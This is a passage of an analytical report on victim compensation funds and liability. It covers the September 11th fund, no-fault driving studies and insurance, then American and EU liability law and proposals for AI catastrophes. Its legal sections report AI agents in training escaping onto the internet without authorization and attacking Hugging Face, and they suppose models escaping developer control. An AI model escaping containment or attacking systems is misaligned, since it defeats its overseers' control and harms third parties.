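Families chose the fund mainly to avoid the emotional distress of a lawsuit. They also mentioned the speed of payment, closure, and doubts that suing would achieve what they wanted. The fund received nearly half of all claims in the last month of a two-year filing window. More than half of the participants who joined the fund called the decision difficult, a quarter were unsure that they had chosen correctly, and 10% regretted their choice.

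Brian Bornstein and Susan Poser found similar doubts in a separate survey, in which 29% were unsure whether they had made the right choice and 7% thought they had made the wrong one. More than half of those who were content with their choice still believed that a successful lawsuit would have brought them more. *Perceptions of Procedural and Distributive Justice* (Bornstein and Poser, 2007) reports an earlier survey of 71 claimants, who were reasonably satisfied with how the fund had treated them but less satisfied with the unequal awards and the deductions.

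The poor prospects of a lawsuit also pushed families towards the fund. Ward (2003) argued in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund* that most lawsuits would fail because no reasonable jury would treat the towers' collapse as a foreseeable result of letting hijackers board with box cutters. Judge Hellerstein's ruling that September suggested this prediction was too confident, but many families had to decide whether to sue amid similar uncertainty. According to Silsby (2008), in *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse*, even those who wanted to sue found few lawyers willing to take their cases, and some were angry that Congress was steering them into the fund.

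In *September 11th Revisited*, Meyerowitz (2023) concludes that Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund expressly to prevent families from suing the airlines. The history is based on more than 12,000 emails that the Justice Department received about the fund, which were combative from the start.

### What families lose without a lawsuit

Hadfield found that besides money, families wanted a lawsuit to provide information about how their relatives had died, a public finding of who was responsible, and changes to prevent it from happening again. Craig recounts that one participant told her, "We got money because they didn't want us to sue". Only a quarter of her respondents thought the terrorists bore more than half of the responsibility. Respondents also blamed others, including the airport security firms, the aviation regulator and the intelligence agencies.

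A lawsuit can produce information even if it never reaches a jury, because during discovery each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. Hadfield gives the example of a housewife from New Jersey who makes the president of American Airlines answer questions about her husband's death. The administrators of a fund that pays without regard to fault have no reason to ask such questions.

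Public inquiries can fill part of this gap. Silsby reports that the congressional investigation left out poorly enforced fire codes, faulty rescue equipment and lapses in airport security. But the 9/11 Commission did examine airport screening and the rescue services' radios, and federal engineers studied the towers' fireproofing, although the families did not control the questions.

Two weeks after the attacks, Anthony Sebok took the opposite view of lawsuits in *Assessing the New Airline Law* (Sebok, 2001). He argued that litigation is a good way to learn who caused an ordinary accident but the wrong way to respond to a national tragedy. He thought that the country owed the victims support whether or not the airlines were at fault, and that Congress was right to pay without settling that question.

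Sebok's argument is a good reason to pay the victims without a finding of fault. It is not a reason to make them give up the chance of a finding in return, since the government could have paid them and let the courts decide fault. But a right to sue doesn't guarantee a public answer about fault, as the settlements of the September 11 lawsuits show.

Hadfield recommends that governments either drop the waiver or create a forum that gives families a simpler version of the main powers of a lawsuit. Such a forum could suit a government that thinks it must limit a firm's liability, because the government could grant the limit on condition that the firm hand over documents and answer questions. None of the schemes in the table gives victims such a forum. California's review of a utility's conduct comes closest, but a regulator runs it, mainly to decide who pays.

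### Do people take less care when liability falls?

Much of the statistical evidence concerns car accidents, because some American states changed their liability rules, at different times, and others did not. By 1975, sixteen states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries whoever caused the crash, and the injured can sue the other driver only if their case passes a threshold. If liability makes people drive carefully, deaths should have risen in these states compared with the others.

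*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimates how no-fault limits on lawsuits affected traffic deaths, using data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted these limits made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies had not separated the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia estimated each effect separately and found that the limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

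NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* summarizes research on whether insured drivers take less care. Simply comparing insured and uninsured drivers would be misleading, because cautious people may be more likely to buy insurance. The researchers instead used instrumental variables. They looked at what happened when a state made insurance compulsory, assuming that such a law affects deaths only by changing how many drivers have insurance. Traffic deaths rose by 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers.

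That second estimate is surprisingly large. If it held over a wider range, cutting the share of uninsured drivers from 20% to 10% would raise deaths by about a fifth, even though the newly insured drivers would still be risking their own lives. States that made insurance compulsory may also have changed other things, such as how they policed the roads, and the estimate would then include the effects of those changes.

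By contrast, David Loughran found no evidence that no-fault laws had increased fatal accidents in the sixteen states that adopted them. His study for RAND, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), compared trends in accident rates and driver negligence between 1967 and 1989, including accidents in which nobody died.

Other studies also disagree about whether no-fault laws increase deaths. According to Cohen and Dehejia, a 1982 study by Landes found that they did, but Zador and Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Two further studies found no significant effect. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, covered all the states from 1968 to 1994 and found more deaths under no-fault, after allowing for the possibility that accident rates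 influence which states adopt no-fault laws. *On the Road Again*, a later study of states' minimum insurance requirements, found that deaths were higher where the minimum rose.

On balance, the research suggests that drivers take somewhat less care when they face less liability. But whether the effect appears, and how large it is, seems to depend on how a study accounts for other differences between states.

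### When premiums follow the accident record

Workers' compensation suggests that a no-fault scheme can also make an activity safer. American employers must generally pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, usually through insurance, and injured workers generally cannot sue them for negligence. The premium often depends partly on the employer's own accident record (experience rating), so an employer with more injuries pays more even without a lawsuit.

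Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 national household survey with new government data on deaths at work. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Benefits could make workers less careful, or more willing to take dangerous jobs, but employers' incentive to avoid higher premiums appeared to outweigh this. The estimate requires some extrapolation because every state already had a programme.

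In the economic model in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, when benefits rise, injuries increase less at firms whose premiums depend more on their own injury records, because those firms bear more of the cost of each extra injury. A flat contribution, such as the vaccine tax, would not have this effect.

### From car crashes to rare catastrophes

These estimates do not necessarily apply to a nuclear accident or a failed medicine. Drivers and factory workers have frequent accidents, so an insurer can learn quickly who is careless. An insurer of rare catastrophes may learn almost nothing from a firm's record. Suppose one plant has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a safer plant has a 0.5% chance. After twenty years, both will probably have clean records, with a chance of 82% for the first and 90% for the second.

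Experience rating would therefore do little for such plants. The insurer would have to rely on inspections instead, as the American nuclear industry does.

The effect could be larger or smaller than in the studies of drivers. Unlike drivers, who risk their own lives, the managers of a drug company do not suffer its products' side effects, so liability may matter more to them. But a limit on liability makes less difference if the firm could not have paid for the damage anyway.

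Researchers will struggle to measure the effect of a liability cap on the number of catastrophes directly, because catastrophes are rare. If one kind of disaster happens ten times in a century, a 6% increase would add about one more every 167 years. The studies of car accidents make it plausible that people take less care when they face less liability, and Viscusi and Moore's work suggests that a charge linked to risk can offset that loss of care. Neither gives a usable estimate of how many more catastrophes a cap would cause.

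### Liabilities that usually survive a fund

A release normally ends only the victim's own claim. The firm may still face several others:

- **Criminal charges.** Victims cannot waive these because they belong to the state. India's Supreme Court restored the criminal case over Bhopal after the settlement had ended it. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the eleven workers who died on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal fines and penalties.
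- **Regulatory fines.** A regulator can punish a safety violation even if every victim has accepted a payment. The law often limits the fine, however, and the limit may be far below the damage.
- **Shareholder suits.** Investors can sue over their own losses, or sue the directors on the company's behalf, as TEPCO's shareholders did.
- **Property claims.** These survive if the fund pays only for deaths and injuries, as after September 11 and in the One Ohana fund, although a cap may still limit them.
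- **Foreign claims.** Courts in other countries may still hear claims that a legislature has ended at home, as the German parliament recognised over thalidomide. But victims first need a foreign court that will take their case, which the Bhopal victims did not find in New York.

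## Who would be liable for an AI catastrophe today

No American law sets special liability rules for a catastrophe involving AI, and no government is known to have created a fund for the victims of one. If a frontier model contributed to hundreds of deaths, the families would have to sue under ordinary tort law, and the developer would have no liability cap or immunity. The developer's expected payment would therefore depend on the damage, on W (the money available to pay claims), and on q (the probability that the claims succeed).

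There are few precedents for estimating q. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls it "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). It is also unclear how much responsibility users share.

### Negligence and misuse by others

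Negligence is the most widely available claim because it applies whether or not a model counts as a product, but the families would have to prove carelessness and causation.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training got onto the internet without authorization and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a system that uses a model to make decisions and other software to carry them out. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a panel of lawyers and technology experts that discussed whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment properly, monitored the agents and reacted quickly enough. A jury would face similar questions after a catastrophe, and there are few settled standards for what a careful developer does.

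Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness, especially if a criminal used the model. Suppose a terrorist kills 200 people with a pathogen after getting advice from a model. Let p₀ be the probability that the attack would have succeeded without the model, and p₁ the probability that it would succeed with it. If the court has no other evidence, the probability that the model made the difference is

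(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The chance that the model made the difference in a successful attack exceeds 50% only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. If the model raised that chance from 10% to 15%, it made the difference in one of every three successful attacks, and the developer would owe nothing. If it raised the chance to 25%, it made the difference in 60% of them, and the developer would owe full damages. Chat logs might give more precise evidence of what the attacker learned from the model. Some courts also use the looser test of whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

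The developer would argue that the terrorist, and not its own carelessness, was responsible. That defence is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, as the airlines found after September 11. AI developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, so they would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. But if several parties had modified an openly released model, each could blame the others.

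It is unclear who would be liable if an AI agent caused harm on its own. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

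The agent's lack of a guilty mind would not defeat a negligence claim, because negligence depends on what the company did. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, made this point on the panel that Keith describes. The gap that worries Weil is widest when the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still caused harm.

### Is a model a product?

Under product liability law, victims could recover for some defects without proving carelessness. But courts developed these rules mainly for physical goods and have disagreed about whether they apply to software. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. This early ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective.

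Victims would still have to prove a defect. To prove a design defect, many states require them to identify a safer alternative that the company could have used. This is difficult for outsiders when the relevant choices concern training data and internal tests. A model may also change after launch, so the parties could disagree about which version the jury should judge.

Product liability usually covers goods that a company has sold or distributed, so it may not apply to a model that causes harm before its release. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that it used only internally. The victims of an escape during training might have to rely on negligence instead, or persuade a court that the training itself was abnormally dangerous.

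### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

If a court treated frontier AI development like storing explosives in a town, the developer would be strictly liable. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the newer version of a summary of American case law, an activity qualifies for this treatment only if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

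The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on risks from AI, argues that frontier development meets this test. Its paper *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares such development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. The second requirement might depend on how a court defined the activity, because millions of people use AI models but only a few companies train the most capable ones.

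The first requirement is harder to assess for AI than for explosives, which have a long record of accidents, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. Plaintiffs could quote warnings from inside the industry. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. But an estimate about AI in general would not prove that a particular developer's model was dangerous despite reasonable care. American courts are reluctant to extend this category, so most would probably wait for a legislature to extend it.

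### Europe's rule for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers AI systems put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer must pay for deaths, injuries and some property damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. A company can normally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The earlier directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. The new one forbids national laws that limit or exclude liability to victims, so a European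 government that wanted to copy Germany's thalidomide law for a defective AI product would probably need the EU to change the directive first.

### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In February 2026, state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois. It would have given AI developers immunity for "critical harms" unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the text of the bill, defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come from one of two sources:

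- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its safety tests at release. It could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The developer had to explain in the protocol whether it used outside evaluators, but the bill did not require it to use any.

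SB 3444 would have removed liability where the harm was greatest. Suppose a careless developer owed $5 million for each death. If its agent killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody, the developer would owe $495 million, but if the agent killed 100, it would owe nothing. If the bill had instead capped liability at $495 million, the families of the 100 victims could have shared that amount.

The bill did not create a compensation fund for victims. They could still have sued whoever used the model, but a terrorist or a small business could not have paid for hundreds of deaths. The bill's exception for recklessness was wider than the exception for wilful misconduct in the PREP Act, the emergency medicines law, but it would not have covered ordinary carelessness.

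Illinois bill SB 3444 offered developers immunity, which Haykel calls a "carrot", but required very little in return. A developer could comply by following another state's similar safety law, so one that already followed California's rules might have gained immunity without taking any new precautions.

OpenAI backed the bill. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, it argued for consistent safety rules across states but did not address the liability shield. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported another Illinois bill that would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents.

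SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. In May, after several extended deadlines, the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the Daily Herald reported. According to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the act requires yearly outside audits and gives victims no new right to sue. Even so, a family with an ordinary negligence claim might be able to use a violation of the act as evidence of carelessness.

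### Bills that would make it easier to sue

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would treat every AI system as a product and let victims sue its developer in federal court. They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care.

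The bill addresses several obstacles under current law. Its definition of a system's design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not treat them as separate from the product. Liability for dangerous defects would cover misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. Victims could also ask a court to infer a defect from the kind of accident, without identifying the exact flaw. But they would still have to prove causation, and the rule on defects applies to the product as it was when the developer sold or distributed it, so a model that escaped during training might not qualify.

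If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, victims could sue the deployer, meaning whoever ran the system, to the same extent as the developer. That would help only if the deployer had more money. A hospital that used a model from a bankrupt developer could face ruinous claims for a flaw it had no way to find. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the law would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

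In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Most victims of a catastrophe would need this kind of protection because they would be third parties who had never used the model.

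The ARCH Act, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute offers to state legislatures, goes further for the worst disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
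- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Because the bill covers training as well as release, it would apply to a model that escaped before its release. Victims could collect the full damages from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives. Deployers and users would have no liability under the bill but would remain subject to other laws.

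SB 3444 and the ARCH Act use nearly the same threshold for opposite purposes. The table shows how each proposal would treat a developer whose released model autonomously caused 200 deaths through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. In this example, the victims' families can prove causation and the developer has published what SB 3444 requires.

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
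|---|---|---|---|
| Current American law | Probably not liable, unless a court finds a defect or an abnormally dangerous activity | Liable | Liable, perhaps for punitive damages too |
| SB 3444 | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable if the model was defective | Liable | Liable |
| CLAIM Act draft | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| ARCH Act | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Even under the ARCH Act, the families in the pathogen example would have to show that the model caused the deaths, and they could collect no more than the developer could pay.

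Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This would partly solve the problem of proving intent, but only for hacking.

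A pending New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. That rule would not help the family of a bystander killed in an attack, because the bystander would not be a user.

Senate negotiators have also discussed a general duty of care for AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would override state AI laws. If Congress took that approach, the effect on liability would depend heavily on whether the final text preserved ordinary state tort claims, because a federal duty of care would be a poor substitute if victims could not sue over its breach.

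### Could a fund still ask victims to waive their claims?

Under the ARCH Act, victims' remedies would override any contrary provision in "a contract, terms of service, or user agreement". The bill's examples are clauses that require arbitration, limit liability, or fix in advance where a case will be heard and under which law. The Future of Life Institute describes the Act more broadly, as including "a bar on forced arbitration and liability waivers". If that bar covered the release that a victim signs to receive money from a government fund, a state that had passed the Act could not run a fund like the September 11th one without changing the law.

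A release is usually a contract too, so a victim who regretted signing one could argue that the ban covers it. A court would probably disagree, because that reading would cancel every private settlement with a developer, and no company would pay to settle a claim that the victim could bring again. The bill also bans agreements that make others cover a developer's liability, "whether entered before or after the harm". The clause on waivers has no such phrase, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of terms that people accept before an accident.

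A federal fund would face even less difficulty, because if Congress required claimants by statute to give up their right to sue, as it did in 2001, federal law would override a conflicting state law. The AI LEAD Act has a similar ban, but it covers only contracts between developers and deployers and a product's terms and conditions, not releases given to a government fund. A legislature that wanted victims to keep their claims after accepting public money would have to make that explicit.

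These bans would have a clearer effect on contracts between companies. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A developer that lost a lawsuit might use such a clause to recover the damages from a customer, and the ARCH Act would prevent this. The clause cannot bind a stranger killed in an accident, who never agreed to it.

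### Bessent and the exemption the labs did or did not request

The Trump administration has argued that liability is a better way to keep AI safe than new regulation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* also quotes him describing the companies as offering to slow down in return for a liability waiver. In a CNBC interview that Pringle reports, Bessent said he would not let the government take over the labs' responsibility or act as their "liability shield".

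Bessent's comments came shortly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to slow the development of frontier models. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that jointly delayed their models might otherwise be sued. Such a waiver would not stop a family from suing Anthropic over a death.

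Bessent's description fits OpenAI's support for SB 3444, but not Amodei's request. The Illinois bill would have limited liability for mass deaths, although it did not ask the government to pay any of the damages and had failed to advance months before his criticism. Anthropic had publicly opposed the bill.

Hawley also rejected an antitrust exemption, but he treated this as separate from his demand that companies pay for the damage their agents cause. A legislator could reasonably support one position and oppose the other.

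Bessent's position would not bind a later Congress, which could limit liability as quickly after a disaster as it did in 2001. The administration relies on lawsuits, which would succeed only if courts resolved the uncertainties about negligence, software and agents in the victims' favour. It has also not said what should happen if a developer cannot pay.

### Measures that would leave lawsuits alone

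Anthropic has privately shared its draft of a federal law, the AEGIS Act, with members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could halt a model if it could foresee that the model was about to kill or seriously hurt over 50 people, or to do damage worth over $1 billion. The threat would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The threshold resembles the one in SB 3444, but it does not determine who pays after an accident. Business Today reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order and that no other agency could halt a model on its own.

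Anthropic says that its draft bill leaves liability intact, but the bill could still affect lawsuits indirectly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Plaintiffs could no longer cite violations of those rules as evidence of carelessness, but they could cite violations of the federal rules that replaced them. The required reports from outside evaluators might also show what a developer knew before an accident.

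The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers on October 9 to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. In November, it advised agencies to be more lenient with companies that report cyber incidents. This would not change whether victims can sue those companies. Leniency might help victims, because a company that expects a lighter penalty has less reason to hide an accident.

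On October 28, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution opposing federal bailouts of AI companies and their lenders. The resolution concerns companies that become insolvent because their investments fail, and it would not be binding even if the House passed it (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). It contains no rule on injury claims and would not stop Congress from creating a victims' fund.

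If a catastrophe made an AI developer insolvent, bankruptcy, the resolution's preferred remedy, would leave victims competing with the developer's other creditors. Lenders with a claim on its data centres or other assets would normally be paid from those assets first. Japan financed TEPCO partly to avoid a similar result. Congress could refuse to rescue the developer but still pay the victims directly and take over their claims in the bankruptcy.

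## Proposals to insure, indemnify or compensate AI catastrophes

A frontier developer probably could not pay for a catastrophe its model caused, and researchers have proposed several solutions. Some proposals would require developers to buy insurance, or to pay the government in advance for the risks they create. Another would charge them heavily for small accidents that could have been disasters, and others would compensate victims regardless of who was to blame. No legislature appears to have adopted any of them.

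### What insurers cover now

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. They have not charged for the risk, and a court may have to decide whether the policy covers it. The report's contributors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not all endorse every claim in it. The lead author works for a company that sells services in this market.

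Many insurers are now excluding AI losses. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies from January 2026. Several insurers filed their own versions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

A few specialist insurers sell AI-specific policies that cover failures such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. A catastrophe that caused $10 billion in damage would exceed the largest limit by a factor of 200.

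Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about AI. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could lead to claims on thousands of policies at once. The systems also change too fast for past claims to be a good guide to future ones. The number of accidents can be disputed too. After September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the two towers were one event or two. It is no clearer whether a thousand wrong answers from one bad dataset are a single loss.

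Trout and colleagues suggest that ordinary business policies currently exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying AI model. Under such an exclusion, if a defective model injured people through a hospital's software, the hospital's insurer would pay nothing, and the victims would depend on what the hospital and the developer could pay. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions for a single business is achievable by 2030, and they expect that private insurers could eventually absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty.

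### The nuclear model for developers

Cristian Trout's 2024 proposal would treat AI developers like nuclear reactor owners for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

The developer would be strictly liable, with only a few defences, such as that the victim had wrongfully caused the accident or had failed to limit the damage. Nobody else would be liable, so the developer's customers and suppliers would be protected from lawsuits, as the manufacturers of Japan's reactors are. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

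Compulsory insurance would partly correct a bias in AI development toward companies that underestimate the risk of disaster. Suppose five companies estimate the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the true figure is 3%. The company that estimates 1% will see the least reason to hold back, and may well end up with the most powerful models. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer that charged every company for a 3% risk would remove the advantage of being too optimistic.

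Trout also expects insurers to act as a kind of regulator. Without a record of past catastrophes, they would have to study how a model might fail and inspect the companies that build it. Insurers often neglect safety research because their competitors benefit from it too. But no single insurer could cover a risk this large, so they would have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and would then share the benefits of the research. A pool might overcharge its captive customers, so Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to set up an insurer of their own.

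The argument for making only the developer liable is that the developer can do the most to prevent an accident, especially as models need less supervision. But a bank that switched off a model's safeguards would then escape liability, even if the developer had no way to stop it. A nuclear reactor has a single operator at a known address, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that a law could sensibly choose one responsible party for an AI system, because so many companies in different countries contribute to it and their contributions are hard to trace.

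### Does a cap subsidise the risk?

A developer can ignore any damage above a liability cap, but Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the law sets the cap well above what developers could pay and makes them insure up to it, they will pay for more of the harm than they do now.

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in assets and causes $300 billion in damage. Without a cap or insurance, its victims receive at most $40 billion. With liability capped at $200 billion and insured up to the cap, they receive $200 billion. The cap saves this developer nothing, because its own assets could never have covered more than $40 billion. The improvement comes entirely from the insurance, so if the law imposed the cap but left insurance voluntary, the victims might still receive only $40 billion.

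A liability cap can shield a developer from damages it could afford to pay. If a catastrophe caused $300 billion in damage and the cap were $200 billion, a company with $400 billion in assets could pay for all of it, but the cap would save the company $100 billion at the victims' expense. A fixed cap that exceeds developers' assets when Congress passes the law may therefore become a subsidy as they grow. A cap that rose with the developer's assets would avoid this.

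The proposal also depends on insurance that nobody sells yet. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which a higher cap would probably not make developers more careful. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest insurance policies at about $10 billion. A law that required $200 billion in coverage would in effect ban frontier development until insurers or the government supplied the rest. Lowering the cap to what insurers offer might well put it below the developer's own assets.

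Even full insurance protects victims better than it improves safety. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes too little care unless the insurer can observe its precautions. Society is also better off when nobody trains a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. This weakens Trout's argument for the cap, which is that liability above $200 billion would only reduce the amount of AI development, not make it more careful.

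The reply is therefore convincing only if the developer's assets are below the cap, the insurance exists, and the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. The American nuclear industry meets the last two conditions reasonably well. AI developers do not yet have the insurance, and it is unclear whether insurers could tell which developers are careful.

### A government indemnity priced by survey

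No private insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers against such risks and charge them a fee each time they train a large model. The scheme would be compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Trout argues that the government already bears this risk free of charge, because it cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or let an important industry fail.

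In its simplest form, the fee would be p × h, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm. A government agency would estimate h. The developers know the most about p, but they would pay less if they understated it. Trout proposes surveying developers and independent experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. This method pays people more if their answer is more common than the respondents as a group had predicted.

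Suppose that each expert has tested a planned model and found either a warning sign or nothing. If the model is dangerous, 60% of the experts find a sign, and if it is safe, 20% do. Before testing, every expert thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An expert who finds a sign then puts the probability of danger at 75% and expects half of the experts to report a sign. One who finds nothing puts it at 33% and expects a third of them to report a sign.

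Each expert reports a finding and predicts what share of the others will report a sign. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. If the others answer honestly, the scores are:

| Answer | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe | Expected score after finding a sign | Expected score after finding nothing |
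|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I found a sign" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "I found nothing" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of expert expect to earn more by telling the truth. Those who found a sign think signs are more common than the group does, so they expect the group's prediction to be too low, while those who found nothing expect it to be too high. The full method also rewards accurate predictions. It doesn't require checking the answers against what later happens, which is an advantage when the event may never occur or may leave nobody to pay.

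A developer may care much less about a few points in a survey than about the fee. If the fee is the average estimate of 200 respondents multiplied by a harm of $1 trillion, a developer that answers 0% instead of an honest 2% lowers the average by 0.01 percentage points and saves $100 million. The government would therefore have to pay the developer more than $100 million to make an honest answer worthwhile.

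As a cheaper alternative, Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk for one another's benefit, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to raise its competitors' fees. The same temptation could also lead developers to exaggerate the risk. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent, fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and forbid participants to run their own surveys just beforehand.

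Even honest estimates of the risk can be wrong. If well-informed experts disagree about whether it is 0.01% or 5%, the fee on a $1 trillion harm could be anywhere from $100 million to $50 billion. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The basis for the fee is a more serious weakness. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear indemnity because its fee depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so it gave the owner no reason to take other precautions. But he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, with rates fixed for perhaps a year at a time. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same, even if only one had invested in safety. The careful company would benefit only when experts lowered their estimates for the whole industry. To reward it directly, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and outside experts would need to know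 much more about each one.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, not save them for victims. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money by a formula known as quadratic financing. If the contributions to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, it receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

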